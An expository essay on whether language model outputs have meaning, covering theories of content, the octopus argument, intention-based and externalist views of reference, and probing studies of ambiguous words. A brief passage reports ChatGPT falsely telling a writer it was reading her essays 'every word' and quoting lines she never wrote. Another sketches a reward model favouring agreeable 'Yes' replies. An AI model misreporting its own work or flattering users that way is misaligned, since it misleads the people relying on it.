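# Whether behaviour or interpretability can show that a language model's outputs have meaning

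## Covariation, content and the kinds of evidence

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Its sentences read as though they were about things such as medicines, court cases or the weather in Lisbon. Linguists and philosophers disagree sharply over whether they really are about anything. Some hold that readers project meaning onto strings of characters that have none. Others hold that the strings, or the states inside the program that produce them, are about the world and can be true or false of it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of this dispute to prior disagreements about what meaning is, because those determine which findings a researcher will count as evidence.

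Suppose an engineer builds a machine much simpler than a language model, a printer wired to a rain sensor on a roof, and keeps a log for 100 days. It rains on 40 of them, and the machine prints "zorp" on 38 of those. It also prints "zorp" on 3 of the 60 dry days. The log shows a strong *covariation*, or regular statistical link, between rain and "zorp". Rain falls on 40 per cent of all days but on about 93 per cent of "zorp" days (38 of 41), so anyone who sees "zorp" on the printout has good reason to take an umbrella.

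If "zorp" means that it is raining, the machine printed something false on 3 days. But "zorp" may mean that it is raining or the sensor is wet. In that case, all 41 printouts were true if dew or a neighbour's sprinkler wetted the sensor on those 3 days. Or it could mean only that the sensor is wet, which would also explain the 2 rainy days without a printout if a leaf was covering the sensor. The counts are the same on every reading, so counting for another thousand days would not show which reading is right.

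The readings differ over *content*, which is how a state or sentence represents its subject matter. Having content makes a state or sentence assessable as correct or incorrect. A state is a *misrepresentation* if its content is false of the thing it is about. Unlike covariation, which only comes in degrees, content sets a standard that an output can fail to meet, so the 3 dry days matter more here than the 38 wet ones.

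### Why covariation leaves content open

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build content out of covariation, and he began by giving covariation an exact form. According to Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. That looks extravagant, but Dretske had reasons for it. Put the threshold at 0.9, and a signal could make F 0.91 likely and G 0.91 likely while leaving "F and G" below 0.9, so that it carried each piece of information but not the two together. Information would also leak away along a chain, since a 0.91 link followed by another 0.91 link can fall below the threshold although each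 link passes. By this standard "zorp", at 0.93, does not carry the information that it is raining.

The definition has two consequences that make information a poor match for content. First, information cannot be false, because a signal that carries the information that s is F guarantees that s is F. Second, a signal always carries more than one piece of information. The sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing and also that somebody is pressing the button. Sentences differ in both respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the first difference with a girl whose spots mean measles only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well.

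Something therefore has to turn the first sort of meaning into the second, and the "zorp" log illustrates why this is difficult. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty its usual name, the *disjunction problem*, in 1984. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, explains it using the crude theory that a symbol in the mind stands for whatever reliably causes it. If a cat called Graycat causes the symbol DOG in somebody, we want to call this a mistake. But on this theory a symbol's causes fix what it stands for, so if cats are among the causes of DOG, then DOG stands for dogs-or-cats and the person has made no mistake. Misrepresentation, Cummins writes, is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content". Replying that cats cause DOG only now and then does not help much, because the link is reliable once the occasion is described in enough detail (this cat, this light, this angle).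 Some errors are reliable even without that detail, since some people take every shrew they see for a mouse.

An obvious repair, counting only causes that operate under normal conditions, removes some unwanted causes but leaves others. It excludes the sprinkler, because on a normal day only rain wets the sensor. But even then rain causes "zorp" by wetting the sensor, just as dogs cause thoughts of dogs by way of images on the retina, so the repair doesn't settle whether "zorp" means rain or wetness. It also doesn't explain why "zorp" should mean rain rather than rain-under-normal-conditions.

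Fodor himself later made a subtler proposal, that a symbol stands for the cause on which its other causes depend. Shrews cause MOUSE in people only because mice do, whereas mice would still cause MOUSE if people learned to tell shrews apart. Likewise, dew on the roof sets off "zorp" only because rain does. Cummins objects that this depends on how one imagines breaking the link. If the wire between sensor and printer is cut, both rain and dew stop producing "zorp". If a cover keeps off dew but lets rain through, only dew stops producing it. To get the dependence to run one way, Fodor has to imagine the cut wire when he breaks the link from rain and the cover when he breaks the link from dew. Cummins concedes that he has no decisive reply to someone who accepts two different rules, but he doubts that the resulting account explains anything. No solution is generally accepted, though many appeal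 to what a state has the function of tracking.

### What the question is asking

The claim that "zorp" means it is raining belongs to *semantics*, the study of which expressions have which meanings. A sentence's meaning includes its *truth condition*, which is how the world must be for the sentence to be true, and a name's meaning includes its *reference*, the relation between the name and the thing it stands for. "Barack Obama was the 44th president" is true, but replacing the name with "John McCain" makes it false, because the two names stand for different men. *Metasemantics* is the study of the facts that make words or states mean what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) likens the difference between the two fields to that between an anthropologist who records a community's table manners and one who asks how any set of rules comes to be a community's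 manners. The engineer's log cannot establish what "zorp" means, because nobody has yet settled the metasemantic question of what sort of fact would make it mean one thing or another, and more work in semantics will not settle it.

The question about language models also combines several questions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) discusses the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." If a model prints this sentence, we can ask whether it has its ordinary English meaning. We can also ask whether the model means something by it, for example whether it uses "bat" to mean the flying animal rather than the piece of sports equipment. A third question is whether any state inside the model is about bats, regardless of what the model prints.

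In ordinary conversation, we tend to get the answers together. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman, Sita, who sees something in the window, thinks it is the animal and says the sentence. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, even though her listeners would naturally think she was talking about the equipment. English allows both readings, and what Sita had in mind determines which one applies.

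With a machine, we can ask separately whether its sentences have meaning, whether it means anything by them, and whether its internal states are about anything. When a departure board displays "The 9.14 leaves from platform 2", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and may well be false, but nobody supposes that the board means anything by it. Infants seem to have states of mind about the things around them well before they can speak. A good argument that a model's sentences have their English meanings may therefore not settle whether the model means anything. Similarly, an argument that the model has no intentions may not show that its internal states are about nothing.

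### How a language model works

Software first cuts a language model's input text into *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4's software cuts into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers. At every layer, a step called attention mixes in numbers from other positions in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers at "it" come to depend on those at "class". The list that the model computes at one layer for one position is an *activation*. The model uses the final activations to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

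Each layer's computation depends on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of words and penalise it at each position by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the model gives "be" a probability of 0.5 after "To be or not to", the penalty is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so when a web page contains a falsehood, the model gets the lowest penalty by predicting the false text as written.

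In *post-training*, developers then train the model further on sample conversations, on human ratings of its answers, or on tasks whose results a program can check. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a separate filter to a neutral model. Post-training matters for the argument about meaning because it introduces standards other than resemblance to existing text. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Anyone who infers this ignores post-training and also mistakes the pressure that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Exposing the fallacy removes one quick argument that a model's states have no content, but it does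 not show that they have any.

Many arguments in this debate concern a model that has learned from text alone and can only output text. In 2025, Hattiangadi and Schoubye still gave "purely textual data" as a reason to doubt that models can refer to things. Such models are no longer typical. Lin describes systems that are trained on other media as well as text, and whose outputs other software treats as actions, such as a database query or a move in some environment. The result then becomes part of the system's next input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "LLM" to models that process images, code and tool commands as well as language, and defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adjust.

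An argument that starts from text-only training now needs either another premise or a narrower target. But adding a camera or a thermometer does not by itself settle whether a model's outputs have meaning, since the "zorp" machine had a sensor from the start.

### Where evidence could come from

*Behavioural* evidence consists of a system's outputs in response to its inputs. The 100-day log is one example. Another is the result of an experiment in which the engineer pours a jug of water over the rooftop sensor on a dry afternoon. The machine prints "zorp", as the defenders of each reading expected. A language model may get an answer right by using a memorised passage or a superficial cue, so researchers have to build tests that rule out both.

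*Internal* evidence comes from examining what happens inside the model. Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a feature off a model's activations, and carry out *interventions*, changing an activation during a run to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner's example is grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should favour "are" over "is", despite the singular noun in between. If a probe can recover "plural" from the activations, the information is present. A 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues found that erasing this information impaired the choice of verb, which shows that the model was using it.

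This is much more than the log provides, but Millière and Buckner say explicitly that it still falls short of content. A state can carry information and drive behaviour even if nothing would count as its being wrong. The same tools can provide evidence of misrepresentation, but only after a theory of content supplies a standard of correctness. Suppose, given such a standard, that a model picks a plural verb for a singular subject. If the probe finds "plural" in the activations at that moment, and shifting them to "singular" corrects the verb, that is decent evidence that the model misrepresented the subject's number.

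Without a theory of content, even impressive findings about a model's internals stay ambiguous. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine two people, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the visual image. She reaches left for things on her right, which is naturally explained as misrepresentation. Yet her visual states depend statistically on the scene as strongly as the other person's do, so the strength of that dependence does not reveal the error. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a similar point against the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that larger and better models are increasingly alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and took this as a sign that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that such measurements show that models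 organise their inputs alike, but not why a given state represents one thing and not another, which is the disjunction problem on a larger scale.

*Historical or environmental* evidence concerns what lies outside the system as it now stands: where its training data came from, which feedback shaped it, who built it and for what, and who relies on it. Two machines with the same wiring and the same log could have different histories. One engineer built hers as a rain alarm, while another built his as a leak detector for a cellar, and a later owner moved it to the roof. Testing or dissecting the machines would not reveal this difference, and whether it bears on what "zorp" means is disputed.

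Suppose the 3 dry-day printouts were errors. The main views of meaning differ on what would make them errors. On one view, somebody must have intended "zorp" as a report of rain, so a machine that has no intentions, and has nobody's intentions behind it, makes no errors. On another, it is enough that "zorp" was already a word for rain among people whose usage the machine continues. On a third, "zorp" means rain if that reading makes the best sense of everything the system does, including the 3 errors. Donald Davidson also required two creatures that respond to the same rain and to each other's responses. Other philosophers would look at what "zorp" leads to elsewhere in the system, such as whether it licenses the conclusion that water is falling from the clouds. On a final view, if learning or selection kept the "zorp" response because it tracked rain, then tracking rain is its function,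 and the printouts were errors because the response did not perform that function on the 3 dry days.

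## The view that nothing is meant because nothing is intended

If "zorp" is a false report of rain only when somebody intended it as a report, then a machine without intentions can produce a report only if a person supplies the intention. The designers of a simple program can do this. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, mention programs that write weather forecasts from data, and whose designers decided which words should express which data. Nobody makes such decisions for a chatbot. When ChatGPT prints "those pieces", no engineer has chosen the phrase or decided which pieces it refers to. Anyone who thinks words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions therefore has to ask whether the chatbot itself has intentions.

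### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), gave the best-known argument that a language model cannot learn meaning. They define the *form* of language as its observable part, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across by using e. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an intent about a window, so meaning involves things outside language.

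In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English at first, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies very accurately, without ever seeing the things the messages are about. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to do to similar messages. A may well find this meaningful, but Bender and Koller argue that the meaning comes entirely from her interpretation. Finally, when a bear chases A and she begs for help making a weapon from a couple of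 sticks, which are all she has, the octopus has nothing useful to send.

Without the animals, the argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data consist only of expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

The third premise is meant to hold for any amount of text. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but not on what the programs do when run. They argue that it would be absurd to expect this model to work out a program's output, because its training data lack that information. Some dispute the premise even for text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), for example, answers the octopus argument by appealing to structure that independently trained systems share.

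The second premise fails for systems that learn from more than text, as Bender and Koller accept. They grant that a system could learn meaning from photographs, or from dialogues that record whether communication succeeded, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intended. They also concede that Java code containing unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a certain input, would offer "partial grounding" to a learner that could interpret the tests. By that standard, the argument does not apply to a model that learns from images or from the results of running its own code.

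The story also includes a prediction about behaviour, that the octopus could not give useful advice about the bear. Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice on such problems. This doesn't refute the argument, because their training goes beyond predicting text. Besides, as *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out, no prediction about tasks that take place entirely in language follows from the claim that form cannot yield meaning on its own. The prediction came from a further assumption, that an octopus without meaning would have to memorise an endless list of messages and replies. That assumption is hard to defend now that models can cope with messages nobody has sent before.

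### From "bat" to every word

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reads the octopus case as one about missing causal links, since the octopus has had no dealings with coconuts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer an argument that doesn't depend on such links:

1. A sentence has a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable communicative intentions and related attitudes.
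2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for the first premise begins with Sita's "A bat is stuck in the window", which seemed false because she had the animal in mind. They add two variations. In the first, Sita overhears the sentence, has no idea which kind of bat the speaker meant, and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. What she has reported depends on the first speaker's intention. In the second, she can see that the thing is one kind of bat or the other but can't tell which. It would be very odd for her to say flatly that a bat is stuck in the window, which suggests that a speaker who isn't relying on somebody else must have one kind in mind.

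The same is true of words that are not ambiguous in this way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130-centimetre boy if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

So far, intentions only determine which of a word's existing meanings applies, so a word with a single meaning would seem not to need them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue from convention that all words need them. A word is just a sound or a string of characters, and it could mean something else in infinitely many possible languages. A community's conventions give it one meaning rather than another, and these conventions are arbitrary and vary from place to place. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in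 Canada but may be about a car in Britain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a speaker must select a particular set of conventions, by having some beliefs about what the words mean and some intention to express a thought with them. They hold that this applies even to borrowed words, following Saul Kripke's condition that whoever borrows a name must intend to keep its reference.

"Boot" is another word with two meanings in use, so it shows again that something has to determine which one is meant, but not that only an intention can do so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when she is talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand. If her surroundings can rule out a meaning she might have wanted, we need a further reason to think that surroundings can never settle a meaning without an intention.

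Slips of the tongue challenge the premise more directly. Stone and Stojnić imagine a quiz contestant who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to use the word "rats." In another case, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

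On Stone and Stojnić's account, the word a speaker has produced depends on which item the brain's language system selected from its store of words, an automatic process that can go wrong. This also explains the judgment about Sita, because her thought about an animal would have led her to select the animal word. Her intention matches the selection, but the contestant's doesn't, and in that case the selection determines the meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that conventions stop "rats" from meaning cats, but they would still have to explain why it means rats, and the contestant's intention doesn't explain that.

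### What would count as an intention

An obvious objection to the first premise is that it asks too much of people, since small children use words well without any idea of what a convention is. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the attitudes they require are *implicit*, so a speaker needn't be able to put them into words. On their account, a speaker's implicit beliefs about what words mean consist in a system of concepts that correspond one to one with the words and model features such as what each word contributes to the truth conditions of sentences. Sita has two concepts for "bat", one for each meaning. A speaker has an implicit intention when such a state is connected to her behaviour in the right way. If Sita says the sentence because she thinks a flying mammal is stuck in the window, then she intends to communicate that thought.

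This answer makes the second premise partly empirical. If an intention is an internal state that stands for something and explains an output, researchers can look for one with probes and interventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to expect that researchers will find none, and each reason depends on how language models work.

### Whether "bat" always gets the same vector

One of these reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of equipment, so nothing inside the model could determine which it means. The *input embedding*, which the model looks up for a token before the first layer, is the same in both cases, but the activations in later layers can differ because attention mixes in numbers from other words.

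Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured what happens to such words in three models: GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each model, they used between 156 and 167 pairs of sentences containing a word with two unrelated meanings, such as the bank of a river and a bank that takes deposits. ("Bat" was on their list of candidates, but its sentences did not pass their checks for any of the models.) At every layer, they computed the distance between the word's two activations a and b,

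d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. In Llama, the median distance was 0.48 in the early layers, 0.55 in the middle and 0.48 in the late ones. Some of this could have come from the word's position or grammatical role. To check, Scott and colleagues measured words in reordered sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The distances there were much smaller, at 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19.

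They also took a smaller set of pairs and replaced the activation at a word in one sentence with the activation at the same word in the other, then let the model finish its computation. When they did this in the middle layers, between 66 and 79 per cent of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence the new activation came from. In the late layers, about 95 per cent matched. The middle-layer results are more informative, because a swap near the end leaves little computation that could undo it.

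The claim about vectors is therefore false beyond the input. Whether the differences are differences of *meaning* is less certain. Models of this kind mix in numbers only from earlier positions, and in "The bank of the river was muddy" the only word before "bank" is "The". The activation at "bank" can't reflect the river, so its distance from the other "bank" must come from the different openings of the two sentences. A better test would compare the distance between two uses of "bank" about rivers with the distance between one about a river and one about money. Proietti and colleagues came closer to this in 2024. According to Scott and colleagues, they found that similar senses of a word cluster together inside pretrained models. Stone and Stojnić cite earlier studies from 2019 and 2021 as strong evidence that models encode fine-grained word senses.

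Even clear clusters would give Hattiangadi and Schoubye only part of what they ask for, because an intention has to come before the word, and the activation at "bat" arises only once the word is in the text. The model selects "bat" at the preceding position, so an intention to talk about the animal would have to show up there or earlier. An experimenter could look there for a state that differs between the two meanings, switch it, and see whether the model goes on to write about caves or cricket.

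### Tokens, sampling and prediction

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that splitting text into tokens removes information a model would need, because tokens are common strings of characters and often not units of meaning. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, could just as well process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing in its vectors that marks those vectors as language.

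But a word cut into pieces isn't lost, since the pieces in order still spell it. A model may have to work out which pieces belong together, but Stone and Stojnić point out that listeners have the same problem with speech. "I want a racket" can sound like "I want to rack it". Human learners and computer models can both use statistical patterns to find where words begin and end. As for the fish, nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are also much alike, and we don't conclude that the brain can't represent colours. Whether a system can represent something depends on the structure that later processing builds, which researchers have to investigate.

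The argument from sampling starts from the fact that software picks each token partly at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how much chance is involved. Sita may choose freely between several ways of telling someone to take the F train, but all of them express the same thought. A model's possible next tokens need not have any thought in common, and the model may answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions.

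We can measure how often this happens. Suppose a model answers the question about the train 50 times. If all 50 answers recommend the F train in different words, chance has changed the wording but not the message. If they name six different lines, the case that a stable thought lies behind them is weak. The argument also has little force at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most likely token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye presumably don't think that an engineer can give a model's outputs meaning by lowering the temperature, so randomness can't be their main reason for denying that the outputs have meaning.

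Hattiangadi and Schoubye's remaining argument is that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have are about which tokens go together. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. A system may need to keep track of trains to predict text about trains, and some researchers report finding belief-like states inside models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that later training works "in much the same way", but this overlooks the other standards that post-training introduces.

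Stone and Stojnić have a better argument for the second premise, although they reject the first. In post-training based on human ratings, developers often use a *reward model*, a program that scores possible replies. Nothing guarantees that it consistently gives higher scores to texts that express a given thought. Imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P." A reward model might score "Yes, it's P" highest if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" highest if Q is right, simply because it gives higher scores to replies with "Yes". An intention also normally commits a person to an outcome and rules out some alternatives, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that maximising a score involves such a commitment. Finally, they rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, on which a speaker intends to affect listeners by getting them to recognise that very intention.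 They see no clear way for a score on texts to amount to such an intention.

This defence of the second premise makes the first harder to believe. Models probably don't mean anything if meaning requires an intention of Grice's elaborate kind, but then it's doubtful that a three-year-old does either. If meaning requires only an internal state that stands for something and explains the words, a three-year-old easily qualifies and a model might too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye chose the lower standard to include ordinary speakers, so they can't use the higher one to exclude models.

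### Why the outputs seem meaningful

People read chatbots' answers as ordinary English and learn things from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by comparing the answers to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand, which happens to look like the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window". A reader, Sita, can't help reading it, and she'll think of either the animal or the sports bat. But once she knows how the trail came about, she'll agree that it means nothing. She has, in effect, been pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the meaning she reads into the trail *ersatz* meaning.

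It can be useful to pretend that a chatbot's outputs have meaning. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot prints "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", the reader will assume that "bat" stands for the animal. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, no reading of the output is correct, but this one is the most likely to leave the reader with a true belief.

People's success in learning from chatbots is weak evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because a chatbot's sentences might covary with the facts well enough for us to learn from them without having content of their own. The "zorp" machine is a better model for this than the ant's trail, since the machine's printouts are useful whether or not they mean anything, while ants' trails are an unreliable source of information about zoology.

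Stone and Stojnić think that the chatbots' failures are harder to explain away. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it printed "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines she had never written. We want to say that its claim to be reading them was false, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that it was false on the interpretation we naturally give it. Stone and Stojnić find this sort of paraphrase cumbersome and worry that, taken far enough, it would leave human speech with no meaning of its own either. The first complaint is about style, and the second has force only if an intention is also missing in the human case, as it is in the doctor's misdirected text.

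### Speech without cooperation

Grice also held that conversation is a joint activity, in which speakers contribute what its accepted purpose requires. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, uses this *Cooperative Principle* to argue that language models cannot make assertions. By assertion he means passing on knowledge by giving the listener one's word. He holds that this requires the ability to cooperate, which in turn requires *discursive respect*, a disposition to weigh the other person's conversational goal properly and act accordingly. If models can't have discursive respect, they can't make assertions in this sense.

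Almotahari argues that chatbots can't have discursive respect for their users, because users don't owe them any in return. If one partner in a joint project respects the other, fairness requires the other to return that respect. Someone who walks away while you are in the middle of a sentence owes you an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is still printing owes it nothing.

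This inference is doubtful because the user may owe the system nothing for a different reason. Almotahari himself suggests that we owe people respect because being ignored can make them feel small, and that present models can't suffer this harm. If so, a system could weigh its users' goals and still be owed nothing, because rudeness can't hurt it. He also allows that respect can exist without a duty to return it, since adults can have discursive respect for very young children who owe them none.

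The conclusion that a model cannot assert anything concerns what the model does with a sentence, and the sentence might have its ordinary meaning even if nobody is asserting it. Almotahari also suggests that a model that cannot assert may not know what words mean, but he presents this as a doubt for defenders of models to answer, not as a proof. He adds that his argument is compatible with models having beliefs about the world.

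### Which findings would matter

Better performance on text would not change Bender and Koller's minds. They considered the possibility that systems trained on separate texts in two languages might one day translate as accurately as systems trained on paired translations, and replied that if they did, accurate translation would not require understanding. But they also say that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a set of objects, so a system that had learned only from text and could do so reliably would count against their third premise. Almotahari would change his mind if models became vulnerable to being slighted, which no test of language could establish.

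The evidence that would persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye depends on how a model learned. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were the same as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. Separate clusters for the two senses of "bat" would then appear whatever those senses were, so clusters in a text-only model could not show that it had learned English rather than English\*. If a model learned from captioned pictures, the two communities would pair different pictures with the same words, and the weights would differ. Researchers might find a state in such a model that occurs both for pictures of the animal and for descriptions of it, stays distinct from the state for the equipment, and controls what the model then writes about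 bats. By Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own definitions, that would be good evidence of an implicit intention.

Their first premise is about what any speaker needs in order to mean something, so no discovery about models could overturn it. The evidence for and against it comes from people, such as the quiz contestant who said "rats".

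## The view that outputs inherit meaning from human language

People can say something about a person they know nothing true about, and some philosophers and linguists think that language models do the same. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student called Luke who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. He reads one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and texts the claim to a friend. In fact Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, even though the only thing of substance he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead.

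Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke, who sends a message about Peano, with ants at a picnic that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand. In Luke's message, "Peano" is a name for Peano, but in the sand it is only a shape, and the ants have said nothing about anybody. The question is whether "Peano" is a name or only a shape when a model trained on the sentence Luke read prints that sentence.

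### Reference without knowledge

Gottlob Frege and John Searle explained names by the descriptions that speakers associate with them. In Searle's version, "Aristotle" refers roughly to whoever fits enough of a list that includes teaching Alexander and writing the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Luke's message is a problem for these theories because the one description he associates with "Peano" picks out Gödel.

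Kripke offered a different account of reference, the *causal-historical* account. Somebody introduces a name for a thing, in what Kripke called a baptism. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and each later use refers to the thing at the start of the chain. The sentence Luke read links him to earlier writers and eventually to Peano, and he needn't know anything about this chain. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, gives the example of someone who overhears a conversation about Botticelli and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta. That person can still correctly report that people were talking about Botticelli.

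Hilary Putnam extended the point to general words. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and taps contain a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. Before anybody knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because people had used it for different stuff. What a word refers to can also depend on living experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points at an elm and calls it a beech, because she relies on people who know about trees to settle what "beech" covers. Cases like these are the main support for *externalism*, the view that meaning depends partly on history or surroundings outside the speaker's head.

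### From Luke to the model

In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, a speaker named Luke refers to Peano without having met him. They conclude that a lack of knowledge or experience can't be what stops a language model's words from referring. They also reject the claim that a text-only model has access only to form. The strings in its training texts have histories that connect them to things, whether or not the model can trace those connections.

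Bender and Koller's octopus, for example, couldn't have picked out a coconut. But the messages it intercepted came from people whose use of "coconut" traces back to actual coconuts, so the word may have referred to coconuts in its replies too. This doesn't flatly contradict Bender and Koller, who argued that a model can't learn what its words stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word can stand for something even if its user never learns what.

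On this view, whether a model can refer to Peano depends on whether it belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to settle whether it belongs, but they think it appears to, since it takes part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways. If membership requires drawing the inferences that others draw, such as that an elm is a tree, a model should be able to do so, because it learns the connections between words.

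They also describe Izzy, whose only contact with the outside world since birth has been a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. If he came to write things like "Get me out of here!" and to converse normally, most of us would presumably count him as part of our community. But Izzy is human and probably wants to get out. A reader who thinks that meaning requires intentions will suspect that we include him partly because of what he wants.

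### Napoleon the aardvark

Kripke didn't think a causal chain was enough for a speaker to borrow a name's reference. Someone might hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to her pet aardvark. Her use of the name descends from uses that referred to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore added the condition that a borrower must intend to keep the name's reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adopt this condition and also use it against externalists. They argue that if one of externalism's founders makes borrowing depend on an intention, externalism doesn't support the claim that a machine without that intention can borrow reference.

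The aardvark example shows that an intention to give a name a new bearer can break the chain, but not that the chain breaks whenever nobody intends to continue it. Perhaps a name keeps its reference unless the person who picks it up intends otherwise, an option Steffen Koch considers in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). A model without intentions would automatically meet that condition.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, argues that the condition is too easy to meet. If a woman who has used the name "Barack Obama" several times tells us that she had no intention of referring to anyone, we will doubt that she was referring to him. Yet she meets the condition, because she never intended to use the name differently, and so would a parrot that has picked up the name.

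Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require an intention, but only a thin one. Luke intends to talk about whoever proved the theorem and fails, so that sort of intention doesn't fix reference. He might need an implicit intention to use "Peano" for whatever its history in his community makes it refer to. Small children presumably have such intentions, although they can't discuss them. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have them too.

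Stone and Stojnić think the aardvark's owner has coined a new word with the same spelling as the emperor's name, rather than reusing that name. They compare it to "racket" the noise and "racket" the tennis equipment, which are two words with separate origins. They point out that "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" can't be about the emperor in its first half and the aardvark in its second. This is weak evidence, because a single use of a name can refer to only one bearer even if the name has two. But if they are right, speakers don't need to intend to preserve a word's reference, because a word with a different reference would be a different word.

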